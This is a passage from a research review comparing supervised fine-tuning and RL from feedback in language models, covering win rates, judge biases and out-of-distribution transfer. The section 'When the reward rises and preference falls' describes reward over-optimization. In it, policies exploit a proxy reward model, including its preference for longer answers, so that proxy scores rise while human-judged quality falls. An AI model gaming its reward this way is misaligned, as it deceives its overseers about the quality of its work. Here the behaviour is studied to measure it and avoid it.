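The RL model's win rate depends heavily on how ties are counted. It is 51% with human judges and 63% with AI judges if only outright wins count, and 71% and 75% if each tie counts as half a win. Excluding ties raises it to 85% and 83%, so the human judges then favor the RL model slightly more than the AI judges do. With 150 prompts, the standard error is about four points.

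An AI judge's choice can depend on which answer comes first, so Weng and colleagues showed each pair to the AI judges in both orders and recorded contradictory verdicts as ties. Human judges also disagree with one another. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that their labelers for InstructGPT agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If two judges each pick the better answer independently and with the same probability, that probability is about 84%. A model that was better on every prompt would then win only about 84% of single judgments. The maximum win rate is higher when one model is much worse, because judges agree more often on easy pairs.

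A model's win rate depends as much on its opponent as on the judge. The largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but only in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of good answers. Ouyang and colleagues used a 175B SFT model as their standard opponent because its performance was near the middle of the group. A much weaker or stronger opponent would have pushed every win rate towards 100% or 0% and hidden the differences between models.

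Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, so RL can raise a model's win rate by making its answers longer. AlpacaEval, a benchmark with an AI judge, corrects for length by fitting a statistical model to the judge's choices and predicting what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. The correction can go too far when a longer answer wins because it contains more useful information.

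### Learning from comparisons

OpenAI's work on summarization was an early demonstration of RLHF on large language models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters, the TL;DR data that Swamy and colleagues later used. After filtering, the dataset had 123,169 posts. The researchers first trained models on the posters' summaries with SFT. Hired labelers then made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries, which the researchers used to train a reward model for PPO.

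People preferred a 1.3B RL model's summaries to the Reddit authors' summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times larger. Correcting for length lowered a 6.7B RL model's win rate against the Reddit authors' summaries by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length also explained about a third of that model's lead over the SFT model of the same size. When labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7, they gave a 7 to 45% of the 6.7B RL model's summaries, 20% of the SFT summaries and 23% of the Reddit authors' summaries.

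Stiennon and colleagues attribute SFT's weakness partly to training on poor summaries along with good ones, and partly to a loss that does not distinguish an invented fact from an unimportant choice between synonyms. A model that only matched the quality of the Reddit summaries would be preferred to them half the time, while a reward model can give higher scores to summaries better than any in the SFT data.

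However, the RL model benefited from thousands of hours of work by trained labelers, while the SFT model learned from whatever summaries Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to train an SFT control on new, high-quality summaries that had taken as much labor to produce. The RL run for the 6.7B model also required a lot of compute, about 320 GPU-days.

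InstructGPT applied the same approach to general requests. About 40 contractors wrote the example answers for SFT, then ranked four to nine model answers to each prompt in the reward model's training set. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The RL stage needed no further human labels. Labelers preferred the resulting 175B model to the 175B SFT model in 73.4% of comparisons (±2 points). Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not just learned its trainers' tastes.

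The experiment compares SFT alone with SFT followed by reward modeling and RL, which uses far more human judgments. It does not test a version in which the contractors spent the additional time writing more example answers.

Ouyang and colleagues varied the SFT data by fine-tuning GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks, using roughly a million examples from each. Against the SFT model trained on the contractors' answers, the FLAN model won only 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model only 26.8%. A poor choice of SFT data thus lowered preference about as much as RL raised it. FLAN and T0 contained many classification and question-answering tasks, which made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

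### A thousand curated examples

*LIMA* (2023) tested how well a model could perform using carefully selected examples and no RL. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65B base model, LLaMA, on 1,000 curated prompts and answers. Human judges preferred LIMA's answer or called it a tie in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with human feedback.

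LIMA shows that a strong base model needs few examples to become a competitive assistant, but it was not a controlled test of SFT against RL. GPT-4, Bard and DaVinci003 differed from LIMA in base model and data as well as training method. A 65B version of Alpaca shared LIMA's base model, but it was also trained with SFT alone, on 52,000 machine-generated examples. LIMA's better results against Alpaca are evidence for choosing examples carefully.

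Zhou and colleagues also report two limits. Writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort, which makes the method hard to scale. LIMA was less robust than commercial products, because an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt often produced a weak answer. A test that takes one answer per prompt may miss such occasional failures.

### The same examples for both methods

A closer comparison gives SFT and RL the same example answers. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, trained three base models on 100,000 examples from each of two datasets, Tülu and Infinity. The SFT arm reproduced the example answers. The RL arm, called reinforcement learning with supervised reward (RLSR), sampled eight answers to each prompt and rewarded those that resembled the example in meaning. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, E, and the reward is the cosine similarity between two such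 lists:

r(y) = E(y) · E(y\*) / (|E(y)| · |E(y\*)|)

Here y is the model's answer and y\* the example. The reward is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so an answer can earn a high reward with quite different wording. They tried a small embedding model with 33 million parameters and a large one with 8 billion. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, in percent, were:

| Dataset and model | SFT | RLSR, small embedding | RLSR, large embedding | SFT then RLSR, small | SFT then RLSR, large |
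|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu, Llama-8B | 4.08 | 8.61 | 7.22 | 10.82 | 10.56 |
| Tülu, Qwen-7B | 8.28 | 16.43 | 14.23 | 15.72 | 17.49 |
| Tülu, Qwen-32B | 14.09 | 19.11 | 20.13 | 19.43 | 20.51 |
| Infinity, Llama-8B | 14.92 | 11.17 | 10.83 | 24.70 | 30.51 |
| Infinity, Qwen-7B | 21.01 | 26.34 | 30.36 | 30.73 | 31.85 |
| Infinity, Qwen-32B | 37.10 | 35.94 | 42.21 | 45.28 | 46.53 |

With the large embedding model, RLSR beat SFT in five of the six cases, by 3 to 9 points. SFT won with Llama-8B on Infinity, and narrowly beat RLSR with the small embedding model when training Qwen-32B on the same data. SFT followed by RLSR beat SFT alone every time, and beat RLSR alone in 11 of 12 comparisons.

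Much of RLSR's lead on the Tülu data comes from the length correction. With Qwen-7B and the large embedding model, RLSR's answers averaged 940 characters and SFT's 1,508. RLSR leads by six points in the table but by only half a point in the uncorrected win rates, 7.21% against 6.74%. With Qwen-32B on Tülu, SFT is slightly ahead without the correction. The clearest case for RLSR is Qwen-7B on Infinity, where the two methods' answers were similar in length and RLSR's uncorrected win rate was 34.96%, against 19.56% for SFT.

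RL can fail to teach a model to follow explicit instructions when it starts directly from a base model. Before fine-tuning, Llama-8B scored 18.0% on IFEval, which checks instructions such as a word limit. SFT on Tülu raised the score to 58.4%, while RLSR with the large embedding model lowered it to 13.7%. Running RLSR after SFT gave 65.8%. RLSR without SFT likely failed because the base model rarely followed such instructions, and an answer that breaks a word limit can still be very close in meaning to the example. Both Qwen base models started above 40%, and RLSR improved them even without SFT.

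The comparison equalizes the examples but not other training conditions. RLSR generated eight answers per prompt, which took more compute. Wang, Wong and Belkin used different software for SFT because the SFT part of their RL software was unstable and produced repetitive text. They set RL's learning rate separately for the Llama and Qwen models but used one rate for SFT throughout. The combined method also had more training than SFT alone, so longer training may explain some or all of its gain.

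### RL added to models from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies more often ask whether RL improves a model that has already had extensive post-training. Weng and colleagues wanted a reward for writing and advice that would not require human comparisons. Before training, GPT-5 wrote a weighted list of criteria for each prompt. During training, another model marked each criterion as met, partly met or unmet, worth 1, 0.5 or 0, and separately rated the whole answer. Programs checked explicit requirements such as length. For prompts with such requirements, the reward was

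R = (s_criteria + s_checks + α · s_overall) / (2 + α)

All three scores run from 0 to 1. The weight α fell from 1 to 0 over 800 training steps, because differences in overall quality become less informative as the answers improve.

RL with this reward improved all four models that Weng and colleagues tested, including the 7B model from the human comparison, by 4.7 to 8.7 points on average across five benchmarks. To test the reward itself, they trained the 7B model again with an existing reward model, Skywork, keeping the prompts and training budget the same. On WritingBench, which tests writing quality, the model scored almost the same with Skywork (58.7) as with their reward (59.3). On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact constraints, its score fell slightly from 57.1% to 56.1% with Skywork but rose to 69.2% with their reward.

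Amazon's open training recipe, *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), ends with a more conventional RLHF stage that uses the Skywork reward. Before this stage, the 106B model went through SFT and six stages of RL on reasoning, coding, instructions and agent tasks. After it, the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult open-ended prompts, rose from 83.06% to 89.05% on hard prompts and from 38.56% to 52.97% on creative writing. Claude Sonnet 4 compared the model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4.

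RLHF improved Rufus-Air nearly equally on hard prompts and creative writing. Its odds of winning grew by a factor of about 1.7 on hard prompts and 1.8 on creative writing, which correspond to gains of 0.51 and 0.58 in Bradley-Terry score. The gain in percentage points was more than twice as large in creative writing, but much of that difference comes from where each win rate started. After RLHF, Rufus-Air still trailed the official GLM-4.5-Air model in creative writing, at 53.0% against 60.3%, although both come from the same base model.

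Both studies compare RL with the model it started from. They show that RL can improve a model that has already been fine-tuned, but neither tests the starting model after an equal amount of further SFT. A direct control would be filtered fine-tuning on the same prompts, using the same reward to select the answers.

### When the reward rises and preference falls

A reward model is most reliable on text similar to its training data, and RL can move the policy away from such text. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by training several models against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, people liked the summaries less even as the reward model scored them higher, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*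 (2026) defines over-optimization as the point beyond which raising the proxy reward lowers the true reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without the cost of collecting human labels at every step. They used one fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. It labeled comparisons, these trained a second, proxy reward model, and the policy optimized the proxy while they tracked the gold score. For RL, the gold score followed the curve

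R(d) = d · (a − b · log d), where d = √KL(π‖π₀)

The starting model's true reward is 0, and a and b are fitted constants. The true reward peaks at log d = a/b − 1 and returns to 0 at log d = a/b. At that point, d is e times its value at the peak, and the KL divergence is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. If a were three times b, the true reward would peak at a KL divergence of about 55 and fall back to 0 at about 403. The proxy reward doesn't show when the peak has passed, so a developer needs fresh human judgments or another independent test to know when to stop.

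The constants depend on the size of the proxy model and on its training data. The trend with model size was clear, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the number of comparisons. Developers therefore can't easily calculate in advance how much further they could optimize by paying for more human labels.

Over-optimization also occurs without RL. Gao and colleagues observed it in best-of-n sampling, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. DPO trains no separate reward model, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found a similar rise and fall in true quality, measured by GPT-4-judged win rates, for DPO and related methods. The formula above fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence,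 although a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula.

Models can often earn a higher reward by writing longer text. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries by editing them, then tested whether their reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit had shortened the summary, the 6.7B reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. Chang and colleagues reduced the reward for overlong answers to counter this bias. However, Rafailov and colleagues found that adding a length correction to the training objective did not reduce the wider problem of over-optimization and may have made it worse.

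Rufus-Air's developers also ran RLHF last, to limit how long the model trained against a reward that is easy to exploit. The choice of prompts still mattered. With prompts from HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Unfiltered prompts from HH-RLHF, another public dataset, damaged coding and instruction following. After they removed HH-RLHF examples with missing or degenerate answers, training on the remaining 75,815 prompts changed the other benchmarks they monitored by at most 1.3 points.

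### Less variety in the answers

RLHF can also make a model's answers more alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2023) compared SFT and RLHF models on summarization and instruction following. The RLHF models' answers varied substantially less when several were sampled for the same prompt.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how this can happen even with an accurate reward model. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge would choose the better one 62% of the time. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, the best policy gives that answer about 148 times (e⁵) as often as the other, or more than 99% of the time. With β at 1, the policy would keep the judges' 62 to 38 split, but a penalty that strong leaves much less room to raise the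 reward.

A win rate based on one answer per prompt does not measure this loss of variety. The loss matters little to someone who wants a single good summary, but much more to someone who asks for ten story ideas or samples repeatedly to get something new.

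## Transfer to changed rules and changed images

Win rates usually come from prompts much like those in training, so they are a poor measure of how well a model handles a changed task. Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests measure this with examples that differ from the training examples in a stated way, such as a new rule in the instructions or a new style of image. The best-known comparison of SFT and RL on such tests is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose title has become a slogan. The paper defines memorization as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but its experiments measured success on changed tasks.

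### One hand of cards under two rules

Chu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images. In their card game, GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and must use each card's number exactly once in a formula that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the out-of-distribution test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contained at least one of these face cards. The prompt always included the rule that applied.

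Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, give solutions for the hand ace, 3, king, 6 under both rules:

| Value of the king | Numbers | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (training) | 1, 3, 10, 6 | (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) = 24 |
| 13 (test) | 1, 3, 13, 6 | (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 = 24 |

Putting 13 into the first formula gives 33, so the model needs a new formula for the same cards. The model can fail by still counting the king as 10, or by applying the new rule but getting the arithmetic wrong.

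The other task was street navigation in V-IRL, an environment built from real street views. The model followed written directions and chose an action at each point on the route. It trained with compass words such as "north" and "southwest", and the OOD test replaced them with relative directions such as "left" and "slightly right". Both tasks had a text version and an image version.

Chu and colleagues also changed the images but kept the rules the same. In one test, they trained on black cards and tested on red ones. In another, they trained on routes in New York and tested on 18 routes in nine cities around the world.

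### Results from a shared starting point

Both arms of the experiment started from the same SFT checkpoint (a saved version of the model). One arm continued with SFT, and the other switched to RL with PPO. Chu and colleagues matched the estimated compute of the two arms, including the compute RL used for sampling.

In the SFT arm, the model trained on prompts paired with ideal answers. In the RL arm, a program called a verifier scored each answer and added a message such as "your formula is incorrect" to the prompt before the model tried again. The model had up to five attempts at each hand of cards and two at each navigation step. A hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

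The OOD results, in percent, were:

| What changed | Measure | Shared start | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | Hands solved | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, images | Hands solved | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Direction words, text | Correct steps | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Direction words, images | Correct steps | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card color | Hands solved | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
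| City | Routes completed | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL raised every score and further SFT lowered every score, but by very different amounts. With changed card values, RL raised the score on the text version by only 3.5 points, and the model still failed on 85% of hands. Jin and colleagues, who followed the same set-up, used 234 test hands. On a test of that size, 3.5 points is about eight hands, or about one standard error of the difference between two independent samples.

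The sample prompts for the changed rule in Chu and colleagues' appendix are also inconsistent. The task description gives the face cards as 11, 12 and 13, but the required output format gives them as 10. If the actual test prompts had the same flaw, the task would have been harder for both arms.

The results for text navigation are much clearer. RL raised per-step accuracy from 80.8% to 91.8%, which would raise the chance of completing a ten-step route from about 12% to about 42% if errors were independent. SFT reduced per-step accuracy to 1.3%, so the model almost never chose a correct action. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of routes under the changed rule, even though the RL model chose correctly on 45% of single steps.

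In the new cities, the percentages correspond to 3 of 18 routes at the start, 14 after RL and 2 after more SFT. The gain from RL is large even for such a small test, but the decline after more SFT is only one route.

### Repeated attempts and reading the cards

The verifier's feedback accounts for much of RL's gain in the card game. Chu and colleagues repeated the text version with the same compute but different limits on the number of attempts. Success under the changed rule rose by only 0.48 points when the model had one attempt and so could not revise its answer. It rose by 2.15 points with three attempts, 2.99 with five and 5.99 with ten.

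The SFT model had not been trained on this feedback, so Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that contained earlier errors and verifier messages. Performance under the changed rule still declined. They concluded that SFT itself causes memorization, whatever the data. However, their additional examples varied the mistakes while keeping the same rule for face cards.

RL also made the model better at reading the cards in an image, while SFT made it worse. The reward in the image version subtracted 1.5 points for misreading the cards, so RL trained recognition directly, although Shin (2026), in a review with the same title as the paper, says the improvement came without explicit visual supervision.

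With card images, SFT's success rate never rose much above 30% even under the training rule, although Chu and colleagues tried ten more runs with different learning rates and with parts of the network frozen. They suspect that the model learned the many calculation tokens at the expense of the few that name the cards. The OOD comparison on card images is therefore between RL and an SFT model that had not mastered the original game.

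### Starting points from which RL fails

When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT in the text card game, every RL run failed. The model wrote long, unstructured answers, in one case a Python program to search for the formula, and the verifier could not extract anything to reward. According to the code page for *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), these runs started from the Instruct version of the model, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, rather than from a base model.

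RL also failed when it started from an over-trained SFT checkpoint. In image navigation, the checkpoint chose fewer than 1% of actions correctly under the changed rule, and RL could not restore its performance. The model kept answering with compass directions when the prompt allowed only "left", "right" and their variants.

Jin and colleagues saved many checkpoints during SFT to see what happens between these extremes. They reproduced RL's advantage over the final SFT model, but found that performance under the changed rule peaked early in SFT and then declined, even as the model kept improving under the training rule. An earlier paper on the same game, *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025), reports that the Llama model's performance peaked at 17.52% and fell to 8.97% by the end of SFT, and that RL then recovered most of the loss. That peak is higher than the 15.0% that Chu and colleagues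 reached with RL, although the training runs differed.

Jin and colleagues also applied GRPO to Qwen-2.5-7B from 16 SFT checkpoints. These are four of the results under the changed rule:

| SFT checkpoint | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.67% | 16.67% |
| 800 | 14.10% | 19.67% |
| 1,100 | 13.68% | 16.24% |
| 1,600 | 12.82% | 9.83% |

The best result after RL only equaled the score of the earliest SFT checkpoint. Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mostly restores an ability that SFT had damaged. Stopping SFT early would avoid some of the damage, but only a test with changed rules shows when to stop, because the loss on the original game keeps falling. Under the training rule, however, the early checkpoint solved only 20% of hands, compared with 48% for the model trained with RL from checkpoint 800.

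### When the instruction never changes

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, propose a simpler explanation for SFT's collapse. Every training prompt in Chu and colleagues' card game contained the same sentence about face cards. The model could ignore that sentence without increasing its loss, so nothing in training taught it to use the sentence, which it needed once the rule changed.

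They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a text version of the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For Sokoban, the SFT examples used the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts replaced these with numbers, letters or random symbols. As in the original experiment, SFT on bare answers worked well on the training task but usually collapsed when the instructions changed.

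A "fake" environment directly tested whether the models followed the new instruction. The prompt called for answers in numbers, but the scoring program accepted only the original four words, so a model that obeyed the prompt would score zero. The SFT models scored 93% (Qwen) and 90% (Llama), so they were ignoring the new instruction and still solving the puzzle. In a similar test with cards, Llama scored 68% but Qwen only 1%. The explanation that the models ignored new instructions therefore fits three of the four cases, and Qwen's difficulties with the changed card rules must have had another cause.

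The remedy was to vary the prompts. For each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues replaced the four action names with random words and explained their meaning in the prompt. For the card game, they varied the values of the face cards, counting them all as 8, for example, or as 7, 8 and 9. They also tried SFT examples with a chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its final answer. For Qwen, the success rates in the card game, in percent, were:

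| Training | Face cards 10 (original) | Face cards 5 | Face cards 11, 12, 13 | Five cards per hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 61 | 23 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 78 | 71 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT, CoT | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT, CoT, varied prompts | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| RL | 93 | 80 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts taught the model to use a new value for the face cards when that value was 5. Varied prompts barely helped on the rule change that Chu and colleagues had tested, because the values 11, 12 and 13 also require arithmetic with numbers that never appeared in training. Nearly all of the improvement on that rule change came from CoT examples. Llama's results were similar, with 6% for varied prompts alone and 86% for CoT examples alone.

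In Sokoban, where new action names leave the puzzle itself unchanged, varied prompts were enough. Qwen's results were:

| Training | Original words | Letters | Random symbols | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| SFT, answers only, varied prompts | 91 | 92 | 84 | 9 |
| SFT, CoT | 100 | 73 | 22 | 28 |
| SFT, CoT, varied prompts | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
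| RL | 90 | 76 | 55 | 10 |

Keeping the model close to its original version was less effective. Lin and colleagues added a penalty to the SFT loss, based either on KL divergence or on changes to the model's parameters. One setting of the KL penalty raised Llama's success rate with random symbols in Sokoban from 0 to 77%, but lowered it on the original task from 92% to 78%. In the card game, no setting raised either model's success rate above 10% when face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13.

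### How far the reply goes

With varied prompts and CoT, SFT matched or beat RL in every column of both tables. This is strong evidence against Chu and colleagues' view that SFT memorizes regardless of its training data. It is weaker evidence that SFT can replace RL, because the SFT models learned from reasoning that RL had helped produce. Lin and colleagues created the CoT examples by sampling 16 answers per problem from a Qwen3-8B model trained with RL on the same tasks and keeping the correct ones.

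RL training did not vary the prompt, so the fairest comparison is with SFT on CoT examples and a fixed prompt. In the card game, SFT still led on the 11, 12, 13 rule, by 86% to 80% for Qwen and 86% to 76% for Llama. In Sokoban, Qwen did about equally well with letters after either method, but with random symbols it scored 55% after RL and 22% after SFT. RL thus preserved more of the model's ability to follow an unfamiliar instruction in at least one case where training never varied the prompt.

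Other details of the experiment favor SFT. In Sokoban, RL rewarded matching the expert's next move, not solving the puzzle, so a different but equally good move received almost no reward. Llama reached only 43% on the original Sokoban task with RL, which is a poor baseline for measuring transfer. But with five cards per hand, Llama did better with RL (37%) than with SFT on varied prompts and CoT (23%). For every method, Lin and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the best average over the test conditions. A developer could not do this without knowing the future changes.

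The format of the answer may matter more than the choice between SFT and RL. When jacks, queens and kings counted as 11, 12 and 13, RL reached 76% to 80% in Lin and colleagues' experiments but only 15% in Chu and colleagues'. In the latter, the model had to fill in the cards, their values and a formula without a separate chain of thought. The models and RL algorithms also differed, so the missing chain of thought may not explain the whole gap.

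Later work also points to the data as the main cause of SFT's poor transfer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that SFT on mathematics transferred to other subjects about as well as RL when it was trained on as many sampled solutions as RL was.

### Changed images

Lin and colleagues worked only with text, so their reply does not address the results on card colors and new cities. A fixed instruction cannot explain those results, because the rules stayed the same. However, the tests are narrow. Shin points out that the model only has to read printed numbers on the cards, and that the navigation task gives it turn-by-turn directions.

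Some newer evidence on images supports the original claim. *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints* (2026) compares SFT and GRPO on the same 3B vision-language model and training set. On V\*Bench, an image benchmark outside the training distribution, the original model scored 64.39%. GRPO raised the score to 80.21%, while SFT lowered it to 57.72%.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, attribute RL's better generalization to how the two methods handle the hardest training examples. GRPO learns nothing from a prompt on which every rollout fails, while SFT makes its largest updates on examples to which the model assigns low probability. To give SFT a similar filter, they sampled eight answers to each training prompt and removed the prompts that the model always got wrong.

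They trained Qwen2.5-VL models to name the object in a photograph or to locate a described object. The OOD tests for naming used artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs, and those for locating used new kinds of images and descriptions. Average accuracy over the four OOD tests was:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.69% | 59.10% |
| SFT, all examples | 56.50% | 57.62% |
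| GRPO, all examples | 58.31% | 59.48% |
| SFT, without the hardest examples | 59.44% | 61.10% |

(Lu and colleagues print 62.10% for the last figure, but their four scores average 61.10%.) GRPO improved on the starting model by less than a point, so its lead over ordinary SFT came mainly from avoiding the drop in scores that SFT caused. On artistic renditions, however, GRPO lowered the 7B model's accuracy from 57.32% to 51.38%. Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the full training data, and even a model trained on a set with 5% hard examples scored 3.74 points lower on the same test than one trained with none.

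GRPO was better than filtered SFT at locating objects in one of the two OOD tests for the 7B model and in both for the 3B model. Most of these runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. When Lu and colleagues trained all of the 3B model's parameters, GRPO scored 50.61% on artistic renditions and ordinary SFT scored 34.99%. SFT on examples of medium difficulty scored 45.03%, closing about two thirds of that gap.

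A robot experiment suggests that RL's advantage depends on what changes between training and testing. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared RL (PPO) with SFT for training a model to pick up objects and place them in a container. RL was much better when the starting positions changed or an object moved during the task, and moderately better with new objects and instructions. The two methods performed about equally with new tables, textures and visual noise. Training on 16 different tables may have given SFT enough visual variety to handle these changes. However, training also included 16 different objects, and RL was still better with new ones.

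## Transfer from mathematics to other subjects

The card game and the navigation task changed one rule or one kind of image at a time. A broader test of transfer is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. Mathematics is the usual training subject because programs can check the answers and worked solutions are plentiful. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published reasoning models this way. RL-trained models consistently transferred more of their gains in mathematics to other tasks, while SFT models often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. The models also differed in size, architecture and data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment too.

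### The same problems for both methods

They started from Qwen3-14B-Base and about 47,000 mathematics examples. The RL arm used GRPO and rewarded correct final answers. For the SFT arm, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, wrote solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. They trained one SFT model on solutions with a long chain of thought and another on solutions that Qwen3-32B wrote with its thinking mode switched off. The scores, in percent, were:

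| Benchmark | Base model | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, no long reasoning | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
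| MC-TACO (common sense) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL improved on the base model in every row. SFT with long reasoning came within four points of RL in mathematics and within two in science, but it fell below the base model in programming, in medicine and on all four tasks at the bottom of the table. Over the four reasoning benchmarks outside mathematics, RL averaged 51.0% and SFT with long reasoning 45.3%. (The paper prints 60.0% for RL, but its four scores average 51.0%.)

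Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index:

Transferability = average relative gain on other benchmarks / average relative gain in mathematics

The index can mislead when a score starts low, so the raw scores are a better guide. RL's rise from 10.7% to 65.4% on ACPBench counts as a gain of 511%, which accounts for about 87% of RL's total relative gain on reasoning outside mathematics. The SFT model without long reasoning has an index of 741.5% on these benchmarks, against 79.6% for RL, because it made a similar jump in planning and the index divides by the gain in mathematics, which was small for this model.

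Some of the raw scores also need careful interpretation. HaluEval questions have yes-or-no answers, so guessing would score about 50%. The SFT models' scores of 2% and 3% suggest that their answers were no longer in a form the scoring program could read. A sample reply supports this interpretation. Asked for a resignation email, the SFT model filled its reply with words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which are typical of long mathematical reasoning. Huan and colleagues found that training had changed the ranking of 158 tokens in the SFT model's reply and 14 in the RL model's. Such a reply would still serve a user badly, but the model may not have lost the underlying knowledge.

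### Longer training

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that some reports of poor transfer come from stopping SFT too early. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B again wrote the solutions, each with a long chain of thought and a verified answer.

After one pass over the data, they saw a pattern similar to that of Huan and colleagues. Mathematics scores improved sharply, while IFEval fell from 64.2% to 54.3%, or to 40.5% with a lower learning rate. But HaluEval rose from 54.7% to 76.0%, which gives further reason to doubt that the earlier collapse on that benchmark was a loss of ability.

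They then extended training to eight passes, or 640 steps. On most benchmarks the scores fell at first, recovered, and finally passed the base model's. These are averages over three training runs, in percent:

| Training steps | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.8 | 41.8 | 37.5 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| 20 | 68.2 | 29.3 | 15.5 | 40.8 | 35.6 |
| 80 (one pass) | 90.6 | 46.1 | 42.0 | 71.5 | 58.2 |
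| 320 | 94.9 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 73.6 | 65.9 |
| 640 (eight passes) | 95.3 | 63.4 | 54.5 | 74.2 | 68.4 |

MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. In the paper's main comparison, GPQA Diamond rose from 44.1% to 63.3% and LiveCodeBench from 37.5% to 55.1%. (The base model's GPQA score is 44.1% there and 41.8% in the other tables.)

Answer length helps explain the dip. On GPQA Diamond, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to 23,300 at step 20, then shrank to 9,000 by the end. The limit was 32,768 tokens, so many early answers probably hit it before reaching a conclusion. On one geometry problem, the model at step 40 pursued an unworkable equation until it reached the limit. At step 640, it made an arithmetic error on the same problem, found the error by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it.

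Repetition mattered more than the number of examples. With 640 steps and small batches, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA Diamond, while a single pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. But sixteen passes at twice the usual learning rate, with no reduction towards the end, overtrained the model and lowered its scores in most subjects, including mathematics.

### The quality of the solutions and the strength of the model

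Long training helped only with suitable data. Ren and colleagues compared four datasets of about 20,000 examples each. Three used the same problems, with long reasoning, with only the final step-by-step solution, or with human-written solutions from a public collection called NuminaMath. The fourth replaced the mathematics with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The results for Qwen3-14B-Base, in percent, were:

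| Training data | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
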